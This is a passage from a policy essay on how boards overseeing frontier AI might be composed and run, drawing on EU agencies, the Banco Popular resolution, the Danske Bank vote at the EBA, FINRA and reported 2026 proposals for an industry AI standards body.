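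Outside researchers did much of the research. They interviewed and surveyed staff and stakeholders, reviewed the agencies' records, and wrote 25 case studies, 20 of them on a single agency. A focus group of stakeholders discussed the preliminary findings in September 2023. The European Commission acknowledges weaknesses in the data. The agencies had not set targets for many of their results, measured performance in different ways, and did not systematically track their impact in each country. The Commission also has seats on the boards it was evaluating and might prefer smaller boards, on which its members would have more influence.

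Despite the long meetings, the agencies were cost-effective and met most of their delivery targets while reducing costs, according to the Commission. When the pandemic began and when Russia invaded Ukraine, they changed their research priorities and produced work that policymakers used. Their large boards evidently did not prevent this, perhaps because staff could do much of the replanning within programmes the boards had already approved.

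The evaluation also included the European Training Foundation, which helps countries outside the EU improve their vocational training and does not have a tripartite board. Its board has 28 votes, one for each EU country and one shared by the Commission's representatives. If each country and the Commission spoke for three minutes, a round of speeches would take 1 hour 24 minutes, compared with 4 hours 15 minutes on a board of 85. If the groups on the larger board used spokespersons, as the ILO's employers and workers do, four speakers could finish in 12 minutes. The length of a meeting may therefore depend more on how many people speak than on how many seats the board has.

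The smaller board did not clearly produce a better agency. The Commission rated all four agencies as effective, and it criticised the Foundation for reporting too little about whether it had met its targets. It also suggested that the Foundation adapt its support more closely to the needs of businesses, employers' organisations and unions, which have no votes on its board. That fits the idea that tripartite seats bring in useful information. But any board will leave some groups out. Cedefop's board includes employers and workers, yet the Commission gave it similar advice about training providers, who have no seats of their own.

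Only one agency in the comparison lacks a tripartite board, and it also has an unusual job abroad, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from its board and how much from its job. An earlier evaluation, covering 2011 to 2016, examined whether to merge the agencies. The Commission confirmed in 2024 that a merger would be too risky and that the agencies could become more efficient by cooperating. It did not propose abolishing the tripartite boards.

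### Who would fill the seats in AI?

These agencies are a poor guide to how a tripartite board would handle inspections or emergency halts, because they do research and do not issue orders to companies. If Eurofound's board takes an extra month to approve a survey, the survey starts a month late. The ILO is closer to what governments want for AI, since it writes standards and checks whether members follow them. But its most serious deadlock left governments unquestioned for a year, which caused no immediate emergency.

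The deadlock of 2012 would be much more dangerous in an AI overseer. Suppose developers and another group had to agree each year on which test facilities to inspect. If the developers rejected one type of inspection and the other group insisted on it, no facility would be inspected. The overseer could avoid this by having its technical staff draw up a provisional list, which would take effect if the groups did not agree on another by a fixed date. Neither group could then gain by refusing to agree, so both would have a reason to negotiate.

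The ILO's approach is more useful for setting standards. Developers know which containment measures are practical, and other groups can describe the failures they have suffered. A year of argument between them may be worthwhile if it produces a rule that companies follow.

The groups on a frontier AI board would be much harder to identify than those in the International Labour Organization. When the ILO was founded in 1919, employers and workers already had federations and unions whose members could elect and replace their leaders. A union leader who accepted a compromise could usually persuade the members to accept it too. Frontier AI developers are a handful of competing companies, so developers' seats would go to the companies themselves or to an association they control. Some proposals for AI standards bodies do reserve seats for industry.

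On the other side, the people with an interest in safe AI include the developers' own staff, users, the hospitals and public offices that an escaped agent might damage, and everyone else a disaster would harm. No organisation can claim to represent them all. The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier work in the industry, but they did not elect anyone to bargain for them, and many of their interests coincide with their employers'. A campaign group may be well informed but have no members whose cooperation it can promise in return for a concession. Unions could reasonably demand a say over AI's effects on jobs, which Houngbo called the ILO's main challenge after his re-election. But they have no special claim to represent the public on containing a model that can break into computer systems.

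Founders could choose the groups themselves, but this would also decide much of the outcome. They could start by offering advisory seats, for example on a committee that drafts standards, and later give votes to organisations that had shown they could speak for their members. This would lose some of the consent that a vote brings, but mistakes in choosing groups would be easier to correct, since a group that already has a vote is unlikely to give it up.

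## When can a small executive committee act for a large board?

A large board can keep all its seats and still act quickly if it lets a few members or full-time officials act for it. Some executive committees only prepare decisions for the full board to make. Others draft decisions that take effect unless a larger body objects by a deadline, and a few decide alone. The European Union has committees of all three types, one of which sold a failing bank overnight.

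### Committees that prepare decisions

In 2012 the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on a Common Approach to the EU's agencies, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Evaluation of European Union agencies* (2012). The Common Approach recommends a management board with one representative from each member state, two from the Commission and, where appropriate, one from the Parliament and a few from stakeholders. With 27 member states, that makes about 30 members, not counting stakeholders. It recommends the same voting thresholds that Eurofound uses, with a two-thirds majority also needed to choose the director.

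The Common Approach also recommends a small executive board where this would make an agency more efficient. The executive board's main job is to supervise administration, spending and audits more closely than the full board can. Eurofound's eight-member Executive Board is largely of this type. Such a committee can shorten the full board's debates but not the notice period before them.

Eight years later, the European Court of Auditors' *Future of EU agencies* (2020) reported that most of the EU's 37 agencies had boards of 30 to 35 members. The auditors concluded that the size of these boards "may hamper efficient decision-making" and asked the Commission to propose reviews where needed. Their survey gives this conclusion little support, since 76 per cent of the roughly 1,000 stakeholders who replied thought their agency's board composition was adequate and only 9 per cent did not. But almost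 half of the respondents were board members, who had little reason to call for fewer seats.

The auditors also say that national representatives on these boards have no mandate to commit their governments, a problem that a smaller board would not solve.

### Who could decide on Banco Popular

Banco Popular was the parent of Spain's sixth-largest banking group, with assets of about €147 billion. By early June 2017 its customers were withdrawing money so fast that it would soon have been unable to pay its debts, according to the European Central Bank's *ECB determined Banco Popular Español S.A. was failing or likely to fail* (2017). EU law allows authorities, led by the Single Resolution Board in Brussels, to take control of a bank in this position and sell or restructure it, a procedure called resolution.

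The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) gives the Single Resolution Board a Chair, four other full-time members and one member for each participating country. Each has one vote, so in 2017, with 19 countries taking part, the full board had 24 votes. Its executive session, made up of the Chair and the four other full-time members, took most decisions about individual banks.

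When the executive session discussed a particular bank, members from the countries where the bank was established also took part. Popular had a subsidiary in Portugal, so the Portuguese member joined as well as the Spanish one. The other 17 countries had no part in the decision. The seven participants first had to seek consensus by a deadline the Chair set. If they failed, the five full-time members could decide by simple majority. Spain could therefore argue about its own bank but could not block the decision, and nobody could prolong the talks indefinitely.

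The full board became involved if a rescue needed more than €5 billion from the Single Resolution Fund, to which banks contribute. Loans and other liquidity support counted toward this limit at half their value. Even above the limit, the executive session's draft took effect unless a member called a full board meeting within three hours. The other countries could therefore intervene in the most expensive cases without meeting about every one. Popular's sale used no money from the Fund, so the executive session could handle it.

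### From the finding to the sale

The main steps appear in the General Court of the European Union's *Algebris (UK) and Anchorage Capital Group v Commission* (2022), a judgment on a later attempt to overturn the sale:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 June 2017, during the day | The European Central Bank (ECB) consults the Single Resolution Board and finds that Popular is failing or likely to fail |
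| 5.30 p.m. | Commission staff start work that will continue through the night |
| 6.59 p.m. | The Commission receives a preliminary draft of the resolution scheme |
| Midnight | The deadline for bids passes; one of the two remaining candidates, BBVA, has decided not to bid |
| 12.33 a.m., 7 June | The Commission receives another draft |
| 3.12 a.m. | Banco Santander offers €1 for the bank |
| 5.13 a.m. | The Single Resolution Board sends the Commission the scheme that its executive session has adopted |
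| 6.30 a.m. | The Commission endorses the scheme, which takes effect that day |
| 7.00 a.m. | Markets open |

The scheme cancelled all of Popular's shares and wiped out one class of its bonds. It converted another class into new shares and transferred those shares to Santander. FROB, Spain's resolution authority, carried out the transfer the same day.

Two hours and one minute passed between Santander's bid and the submission of the scheme. The Commission then had up to 24 hours by law to endorse the scheme or object, and it took 77 minutes. If it had taken the full 24 hours, the markets would have been open for most of a day before anyone knew whether the sale would go ahead.

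### Five weeks of preparation

The executive session could act overnight because several authorities had been preparing for weeks. According to the Single Resolution Board (2017), a crisis group convened by the ECB first met on 2 May. On 23 May the Board hired the accounting firm Deloitte to value Popular, and a day later it asked the bank for the necessary information. On 2 June the ECB warned that Popular might be unable to pay what it owed within a week.

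The next day, the executive session told FROB to start looking for a buyer. Popular had already been trying to sell itself, so FROB could approach the five potential buyers from that process and give those who took part access to documents the bank had collected. Two of the five declined and the ECB excluded a third, which left Santander and BBVA. On 6 June, Deloitte delivered a best estimate of minus €2 billion for the bank's value, within a range from minus €8.2 billion to plus €1.3 billion. Commission experts had meanwhile helped prepare a template for the decision.

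The formal plan was less useful. In December 2016 the executive session had decided that if Popular failed, it would rebuild the bank's capital by making shareholders and some creditors absorb the losses. But Popular ran out of cash, which that remedy might not have replaced quickly enough, so the Board sold the bank instead. The up-to-date information and the list of buyers were still useful, even though the planners had expected a different kind of failure.

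An AI overseer would need similar preparation, but it might not get five weeks' warning of an escaped AI agent. The overseer could keep a current list of the people at each developer who can shut down its systems, a record of the hospitals and other services that depend on each system, and draft orders for several types of incident. When an incident occurred, the staff would have to fill in the details of the relevant order and put it to the committee.

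Preparation also created a risk of leaks. On 31 May Reuters reported, citing an anonymous EU official, that Popular might have to be wound down if it did not find a buyer. The Single Resolution Board disputed the article, but the ECB later found that withdrawals from that day on were especially significant. Consulting fewer people did not prevent this leak, but it makes leaks less likely, which would matter just as much to an overseer planning an unannounced inspection.

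It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from having a small committee, and it was lucky that anyone bid. In the earlier example, where the chair had an 80 per cent chance of reaching each member within two hours, the chance of reaching at least three members of a committee of five would be 94 per cent, slightly lower than the 97 per cent chance of reaching at least 24 out of 35. If the five work full time and take turns to be on call, so that the chance of reaching each is 95 per cent, the chance of reaching at least three rises to 99.9 per cent. The executive session's main advantage may therefore have been its full-time members rather than its size.

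### Five years in court

Investors who lost money soon went to court. In *Algebris*, two fund managers whose bonds had become worthless argued that the European Commission could not have assessed the scheme properly in 77 minutes. *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017) gave them some reason for suspicion, since its reasoning is just a statement that the Commission agrees with the scheme and with the Single Resolution Board's explanation of why it is in the public interest.

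The General Court of the European Union rejected the argument, concluding that the Commission already knew the essential content when the final text arrived. The Commission had attended daily meetings about Popular from 30 May, had a permanent observer at the Board with access to all documents, and had seen earlier drafts. The court dismissed four other actions over Popular on the same day in June 2022 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme*, 2022).

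The Commission could approve the scheme so fast because it was involved, but that involvement also makes its approval a weaker check. Officials who have helped to write a decision are less likely to object to it. A board that must review a committee's decisions in an hour could face the same problem. It needs to follow the preparation closely enough to understand the draft, preferably through people who do not help to write it.

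The investors also had to know whom to sue. The executive session had written the scheme, and in 2022 the General Court accepted an action against the scheme. The Court of Justice set aside that part of the ruling on 18 June 2024, according to its official notice, *Wyrok Trybunału (wielka izba) z dnia 18 czerwca 2024 r* (2024). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), in a case about the Russian bank Sberbank, likewise treated a scheme as a preparatory act that nobody can challenge on its own. Investors have to challenge the Commission's endorsement, because it gives the scheme legal effect.

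This makes the institution with final authority answer for the decision in court. But the founders of an AI overseer should state in the treaty whether a developer must sue the committee or the board, so that the developer does not spend seven years finding out.

The Board also took a long time to decide on compensation. A year after the sale, Deloitte sent it an estimate of whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. In March 2020 the Board decided that they were not entitled to compensation. A slow review is more tolerable when money can repair a mistake, and an overseer could similarly compensate a developer for an unjustified halt.

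### Why the Commission had to approve the sale

The EU could not leave the whole decision to five full-time officials. In its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court of Justice allowed an institution to delegate clearly defined executive powers, because judges can check their use against objective criteria. It ruled out delegating discretion wide enough to make economic policy, because that would bring about an "actual transfer of responsibility".

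The Commission originally proposed that it would decide whether to resolve a bank and set the framework, while the Single Resolution Board would work out the details. In October 2013 the Council's lawyers warned that some of those details still involved too much discretion. Legislators could either define the Board's powers more precisely or involve an EU institution in using them. They chose to let the Board write the whole scheme but made the scheme depend on the Commission and, for some questions, the Council.

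If the Commission thinks a scheme is not in the public interest, it has 12 hours to propose that the Council object. The Council can also object if the Commission materially changes the amount of money the scheme takes from the Fund. In *Algebris*, the General Court held that the Commission must actually assess the discretionary parts of a scheme before it takes effect. A larger body therefore can't satisfy *Meroni* by letting a deadline pass without reading the draft.

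Later rulings have made the doctrine less restrictive. The European Court of Auditors notes that agencies may now hold precisely defined powers to regulate or intervene, as long as courts can review how they use them. The EU's aviation, trademark and financial markets agencies can take certain technical decisions without the Commission's formal approval.

The EU's Single Resolution Board does not need the European Commission's approval to refuse to act. In 2018 it declined to resolve ABLV, a failing Latvian bank. ABLV argued that the Board could not decide this without the Commission. *Another Piece of the Puzzle of the Non-Delegation Doctrine* (Budinska) explains that the question was when an EU agency may exercise discretion. The Court of Justice dismissed ABLV's appeal in December 2025 (MLex, *ABLV loses ECJ appeal over Single Resolution Board's no-resolution decision*, 2025), and the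 Board welcomed the confirmation that it can refuse without further endorsement.

The Board can thus refuse on its own, but needs the backing of an EU institution to act. An AI overseer might want the reverse in emergencies. The full board can lift an unnecessary temporary halt the day after its committee orders it, but if the committee wrongly refuses to order one, the system keeps running and the rest of the board may not even know that anyone asked. The rules could let the committee order a short halt on its own and require it to report every refusal to the full board immediately.

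*Meroni* would not bind an organisation that states created under their own treaty, but a committee would still need a legal basis for its powers. When ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, briefed its board on the Common Approach in 2012, it singled out the idea of an executive bureau with more powers than the board's existing working groups. It also warned that agencies could not anticipate decisions that were up to the EU institutions. Since the leaders' September call on frontier AI is not binding, a committee set up under it could only advise.

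### Ten working days or 48 hours

The ECB also supervises banks through a specialised committee, and a larger body can object to its decisions. National supervisors and ECB representatives sit on this committee, the Supervisory Board, which prepares decisions about the euro area's most important banks. The EU treaties give the final say to the Governing Council, which consists of the national central bank governors and the ECB's six-member Executive Board, so legislators could not transfer that authority by an ordinary regulation.

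In 2013, the EU adopted a non-objection procedure for banking supervision at the European Central Bank. A complete draft decision from the Supervisory Board is adopted unless the Governing Council objects within a set period of at most ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. The Governing Council must give written reasons for an objection and cannot amend the draft itself, which prevents it from reopening every compromise the supervisors have reached.

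Ten working days is at least two calendar weeks, which might be acceptable for approving an AI model. The 48-hour emergency limit would be acceptable for ordering an inspection but usually too long for ordering a halt. Both are upper limits, and the Governing Council can respond faster. On 5 June 2017 it considered whether to object to the Bank of Spain's emergency lending to Popular, and it allowed the lending the same day. That decision followed a separate procedure, which also lets a measure proceed if the Council doesn't object.

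The Governing Council can also delegate routine supervisory decisions to senior ECB managers, including many checks on whether newly appointed bank directors are suitable. The managers may decide only cases that meet criteria set in advance, and the others go through the normal procedure. An AI overseer could let its staff approve minor model updates on the same terms, if the criteria were strict enough to exclude any update that gave a model dangerous new abilities.

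### A small board that decides alone

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) gives more power to its smaller board. Its Executive Board has six full-time members, including the Chair, and makes the binding decisions about the financial firms AMLA supervises directly. National authorities sit on a separate General Board, which helps write common rules and can give its opinion on the Executive Board's draft decisions. The national member from the country where a firm is established may join the Executive Board's discussion of that firm.

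The European Banking Authority leaves comparable decisions to a board of national supervisors, who declined to adopt a recommendation over money laundering at Danske Bank. AMLA's design still draws on the national authorities' knowledge but prevents them from voting down a measure against a firm. AMLA will not start supervising firms directly until 2028, so it is too early to tell whether this works better.

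The table shows how much power each small body has and the maximum time a larger body has to stop it.

| Decision | Small body | Role of the larger body | Time to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's budget or work programme | Executive board prepares it | Full board must approve it | No fixed limit |
| Decision about a bank the ECB supervises | Supervisory Board drafts it | Governing Council can object | 10 working days, or 48 hours in an emergency |
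| Resolution of a failing bank | Executive session adopts the scheme | Commission endorses or objects; Council can object on some grounds | 24 hours |
| Resolution using over €5 billion from the Fund | Executive session drafts the scheme | Any member can call a meeting of the full board | 3 hours, before the Commission's review |
| Measure against a firm AMLA supervises | Executive Board decides | General Board can give an opinion | No power to stop it |

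### Who decides under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Commission, rather than a board of member states, makes the most important decisions about general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Working through its AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

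Each member state has a representative on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises the Commission. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert, for example when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission must inform the Board before using its powers in response, but does not need the Board's consent.

No single government can veto a measure at that stage, and national delegates do not have to meet to vote. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert, so a model stays on the market while officials consider the alert. The experts therefore have less influence than the seabed authority's technical commission has over mining licences. They could have more influence if the Commission had to respond publicly within a day.

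The Commission's powers to enforce these rules have applied only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge how fast it will use them in an emergency. It decided on Popular in 77 minutes, which is encouraging, but it had been following that case for five weeks and had a draft from a specialised body. According to the investors in *Algebris*, it used an urgent written procedure, in which departments that don't object by a deadline are taken to agree. For AI, its own staff would have to prepare the decision, and developers may be less forthcoming than a bank that has told its supervisor it is failing.

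A new international overseer could not easily copy this arrangement. The Commission can decide because the EU already has treaties, courts and a parliament that can dismiss the whole Commission. The overseer would have to create similar checks or rely on its board to provide them.

### Members without a seat

A small committee saves time by leaving most members out. The Single Resolution Board reduces the unfairness by inviting the countries most directly concerned to its executive session. Its full board writes the procedural rules for that session, as it did in the Single Resolution Board (2015) decision. But the 17 national authorities absent from the Banco Popular decision, and investors outside Spain and Portugal, had to trust those who took part.

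Inviting the countries concerned works for banks because most do business mainly in a few countries. A frontier AI model may have users in nearly every country, so an overseer that applied the same test would have to invite all its members. Inviting only the developer's home government would keep the meeting small, but that government is the most likely to defend the company, and the countries facing the damage would have no voice. The overseer could instead invite the home government and a few countries that had reported serious incidents involving the model, without letting either group block a decision.

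Board members without a seat on the committee could also review an order after it took effect. If a halt lapsed after a week unless the board renewed it, absences would favour the developer. If it continued until a majority voted to lift it, the committee could keep a system switched off with the support of a minority of members. That power would be harder to justify the more members the committee excluded.

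## What happens when the overseen, or their national supervisors, sit on the board?

A board can fail to act because of its members' own interests, whatever its size or voting rule. In 2019, two national supervisors accused of missing a huge money-laundering scandal sat on the board that judged them, and both voted. The EU later kept national supervisors off the board that makes decisions at its Anti-Money Laundering Authority. An AI overseer could have the same problem, since both AI developers and their home governments have a claim to seats.

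### The vote on Danske Bank

About €200 billion of suspicious transactions flowed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, between 2007 and 2015. Gronholt-Pedersen (2019) reported that the Danish and Estonian supervisors publicly blamed each other. In September 2018 the European Commission asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) to investigate both supervisors. The EBA checks that national supervisors apply EU banking law, rather than supervising banks directly, and it can issue a formal recommendation to a supervisor that has broken that law.

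In such a case, a panel of the EBA's chair and six board members from uninvolved countries examines the evidence and can propose a draft recommendation. The Board of Supervisors, where the head of each EU country's banking supervisor has a vote, then decides by simple majority.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) opened its formal investigation on 18 February 2019. The panel's draft found breaches of three EU directives between 2007 and 2014, according to the EBA's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019). The Board of Supervisors rejected the draft on 16 April, 57 days after the investigation began. Thirteen supervisors, including the Danish and Estonian ones, voted against it, and 12 abstained. Only France's supervisor voted in favour, according to Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal* (2021).

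The minutes, published as the European Banking Authority's *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), record the arguments but don't name most of the members who made them. The Danish and Estonian members said the facts did not support the findings and the legal analysis went too far. Others worried that the EBA was applying current standards to past conduct, and doubted that the directives set duties clear enough for a supervisor to breach. Many thought the two authorities had cooperated well. Some would have preferred a peer review, which could criticise the supervisors without finding that they had broken the law.

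One member supported the draft, arguing that the procedure was meant to identify poor supervision and recommend improvements, not to serve as a criminal trial. The member also argued that the EBA had a duty to consider a case that EU institutions had asked it to take up.

### Was it the members' interests or the law?

Without the two accused supervisors, the vote would have been 11 to one with 12 abstentions, so they did not decide the outcome. The Danish FSA (2019), Denmark's supervisor, made the same point soon afterwards. The other members had no direct stake in the case, and their legal doubts may have been sincere. Jesper Berg, who headed the Danish FSA, said in its *Comment EBA investigation* that the procedure was the wrong instrument for events that began in 2007.

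But the other members shared an interest with the accused. Several acknowledged that there had been failings, and that critics could say the same of other supervisors whose banks had failed or broken the rules. Anyone who voted for the finding would have helped set a standard for judging their own authority. They also knew the accused well. Earlier in the same meeting, the Board had approved Berg for a second term on the EBA's Management Board.

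Only one supervisor voted for the panel's draft, so at least five of the six board members on the panel did not. Some of them complained that the timetable was short and that the panel had little involvement in assessing the two authorities' replies. Others may have changed their minds under pressure. The European Court of Auditors' *Special Report* (2021) found written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members while they were deliberating. The EBA's rules did not specify whether other board members could approach panel members.

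The Commission had asked for the investigation but had no vote and was not present for the discussion. The EBA had refused to show it any documents beforehand, citing professional secrecy. The Commission received the draft a month after the Board had rejected it.

A year earlier the same board had found a breach of EU law in a case about Pilatus Bank in Malta, even though the Maltese member took part in the vote. This is only limited evidence that a conflict of interest does not always stop a board from acting, because the recommendation was addressed to Malta's financial intelligence unit and the Maltese member worked for a different authority. In its only two investigations of this kind, the board found against an authority with no seat and cleared two that had seats. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the Danske case involved older versions of the law.

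### What the reform left alone

When the Board voted on Danske Bank, its rules barred members with a "material" conflict of interest from voting, but did not count working for the accused authority as such a conflict. The EBA later explained that, while it was being set up, the Commission had advised that the law was not meant to exclude any member from any vote. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, thought that such members' duty to act only in the EU's interest should have kept them from voting anyway.

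Since January 2020, Article 42 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010), as amended, has explicitly required members to declare any interest that might affect their independence and to stay out of the discussion and the vote. The EBA's new policy also covers members who work for a different authority in the same country, so the Maltese member could no longer vote in a case like Pilatus.

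The reform left the other national supervisors in charge. The Danske draft would have failed even under the new rule. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2021 that the main shortcomings in the EBA's governance remained, and that the EBA had become reluctant to investigate breaches of money-laundering law.

Secrecy also protected the members who voted. According to MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021), EBA staff had advised the authority to publish their report on the case. The EBA released the report and the voting record only in October 2021, after a member of the public complained to the Ombudsman. It argued that publishing votes would expose members to pressure from banks and others who expected them to defend national interests. Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, replied in her *Decision on the European Banking Authority's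 refusal to grant public access* (2022) that secrecy could make undue pressure more likely, because outsiders could not see how members had voted. She was also concerned about pressure from colleagues under investigation, who attend the meeting whether or not votes are published.

An AI overseer may have better reasons for secrecy, since publishing its debates could reveal a fault that attackers could exploit. It could still publish each member's vote and withhold the technical evidence until the developer has fixed the fault.

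### FINRA's public majority

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) lets the companies it oversees help govern it. It is a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates brokerage firms in the United States, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. FINRA's board has both industry and public governors, and the public governors must outnumber the industry ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

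They warn of "composition drift", in which public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. For example, a governor might join the board as an outsider and later consult for a brokerage firm, but still count as a public governor.

A small public majority gives little protection against this. Suppose a board has 11 public and ten industry governors, and the industry governors always vote together. If each public governor independently has a 10 per cent chance of siding with them, industry will win 69 per cent of the time, because it needs only one extra vote. With 15 public governors and six from industry, it needs five extra votes and will win only about 1 per cent of the time. A small majority is safer in practice than in this example, because real industry governors sometimes disagree with one another. However, public governors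 with similar careers may tend to side with industry together, which would make even a large majority less safe.

FINRA also has the SEC above it, so an industry-friendly board does not have the last word.

### The AI bodies modelled on FINRA

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI based on FINRA. Developers would at first voluntarily give the body their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need to hire top researchers and buy a great deal of computing power.

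In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis writes only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that most board members would be independent and that some would be Turing Award winners. According to TechCentral, industry and government representatives would sit alongside the experts. Hassabis did not publish a number of seats or a voting rule.

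The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within about a day. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with its direction but had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. The US government considered a version based on FINRA. Bloomberg reported that this version would come under the SEC. Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

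That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

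The authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not yet explained how it would enforce them (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Candidates for chair reportedly included the former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. The reports from late September did not give the number of board seats or how many would go to the companies.

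Without a public supervisor, the Standards Authority would lack an important part of FINRA's design. Even an entirely independent board could have no remedy if a company stopped paying or withheld a model. The companies' representatives might reply that they had wanted federal oversight and that a voluntary body is better than none while the federal government decides what to do. Some of them still hope for a relationship with the government later.

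Both plans start from the United States, so even a board independent of AI companies could represent only one country. Hassabis hopes that an American body would lead to shared international standards, and would apply its tests to frontier models from any country, but he does not explain how it would make Chinese developers submit theirs. TechCentral points out that nothing in his framework gives African governments a voice in a body that could decide which models reach their markets. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will probably be reluctant too.

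### Should developers have seats?

Developers have knowledge that an overseer needs. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that the expertise to test frontier models properly is increasingly concentrated in private companies. A standard written without that expertise might require a test that does not measure what it is meant to, or a containment method that nobody can use. For this reason, Hassabis would consult developers on the first tests, but he wants the body eventually to write its own and keep them secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

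A second argument for giving developers seats is that they may be more willing to open their systems to a body they trust. Outside evaluators now see only what a company chooses to show them, usually under a confidentiality agreement that covers a single release. However, an overseer that gained access this way would depend on the developers' goodwill and might hesitate to criticise them. A legal right to examine models would be more reliable, if governments were prepared to grant it.

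Developers may also comply more readily with rules they helped to write, as employers sometimes do at the International Labour Organization. The quick endorsements of Hassabis's plan are weak evidence for this, because endorsing a voluntary scheme commits a company to very little.

A company with a vote on the board could help decide its own case. If the companies also fund the body, even its independent members may hesitate to upset them. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

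Board papers would also contain rivals' secrets. For up to 30 days before each release, the body would know what a new model could do and where its safeguards failed. A board member from a competing company could use this to change that company's launch date or copy a feature. Each additional recipient gives spies another target, and some test results could reveal vulnerabilities that matter to national security.

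Companies on the board could also influence which questions it takes up. In Hassabis's plan, the body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, and so which companies it oversees. A developer could press for a threshold just above its own next model, or for tests too expensive for a smaller rival to pass. The company could defend either request on technical grounds, so neither would look like a conflict of interest in the minutes.

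Developers might judge more strictly than the EBA's supervisors did, since a company gains when the board delays a rival's model. But the company also knows that the board may later apply the same standard to its own model. It could therefore be too harsh on a small competitor and too lenient on a practice that all the large developers share. On balance, the board's need for technical knowledge justifies giving developers a large part in drafting standards, but not a vote on individual cases.

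### How much can the remedies fix?

Non-voting advisory seats would let developers contribute their knowledge without deciding cases. Such seats are useful only if they come with rights to see documents and to speak, as the Commission learned in the Danske case. A developer's adviser would not need to see other companies' test results, so the overseer could limit these rights to general standards and the developer's own cases.

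Recusal, in which a member with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision, works best when only one or two members have that conflict. If three developers had seats and the board was considering a halt to one company's model, the other two would also have a stake in the outcome, and all three would have to leave. Recusal would be even more awkward for governments. The United States would have to sit out most decisions about leading developers, while China could vote on orders that held back its competitors. Excluding both would remove the two governments best able to enforce a decision.

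The accused also needs a chance to answer. The Danish and Estonian supervisors could reasonably want to explain themselves to the Board, but they did not need to stay for the vote. An AI overseer could hear the developer and its home government, then ask both to leave before the vote. It should ban private approaches to the people preparing the case, as the auditors recommended after the attempts to lobby the EBA's panel.

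The European Banking Authority (EBA) now publishes its board members' declarations of interest. If a member breaks the conflict rules, the chair must review the decisions that member took part in, according to the EBA's *Conflicts of interest of members of the governing bodies and other committees*. An AI overseer that halts a model should carry out such a review quickly, since the developer may otherwise lose months of business because of a decision influenced by a conflict of interest.

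Cooling-off periods restrict what people can do after they leave. The EBA's executive director, Adam Farkas, attended the board meeting on Danske Bank and later left to run one of the world's largest financial lobby groups. The EBA allowed the move on conditions that included a two-year ban on professional meetings with his former subordinates. The Ombudsman said the EBA should have forbidden the move, and had also failed to cut off his access to confidential information immediately, according to EUobserver's *Ombudsman slams EU bank watchdog for 'revolving doors'*. Even two years is a long time in AI. A longer ban would better protect secrets but discourage the few people with the right skills from working for the overseer, unless the overseer paid them during the ban.

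An independent majority does more to limit the companies' power, if the rules define independence. Paul Christiano is reportedly among the Standards Authority's potential scientific advisers, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. He advises the US government's AI testing centre and was recently appointed to the board of OpenAI's foundation. His expertise is the reason to ask him, but the rules would have to specify whether someone with such a position counts as independent. They should also require members to renew their declarations of interest every year, to catch conflicts that arise after appointment.

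Funding matters as much as board seats. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that AI companies should pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would give the companies less influence over the standards, but governments or foundations would have to provide the rest of the money every year.

Changing the default might have made more difference to the Danske case than any of these rules. If the panel's draft had taken effect unless a majority of all 28 members voted against it, opponents would have needed 15 votes. They had 13, including the two from the accused. Some of the 12 who abstained might have voted against the draft if abstaining had no longer been enough to defeat it, but the voting record would then have shown their opposition.

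## Who would sit and vote in the international bodies proposed for frontier AI?

Researchers have designed several international bodies for frontier AI, and China has founded one, but most of the designs leave the voting rule to be decided later. The main exception is a draft treaty on artificial superintelligence (AI that is much better than humans at every mental task), which would at first give votes only to the United States and China.

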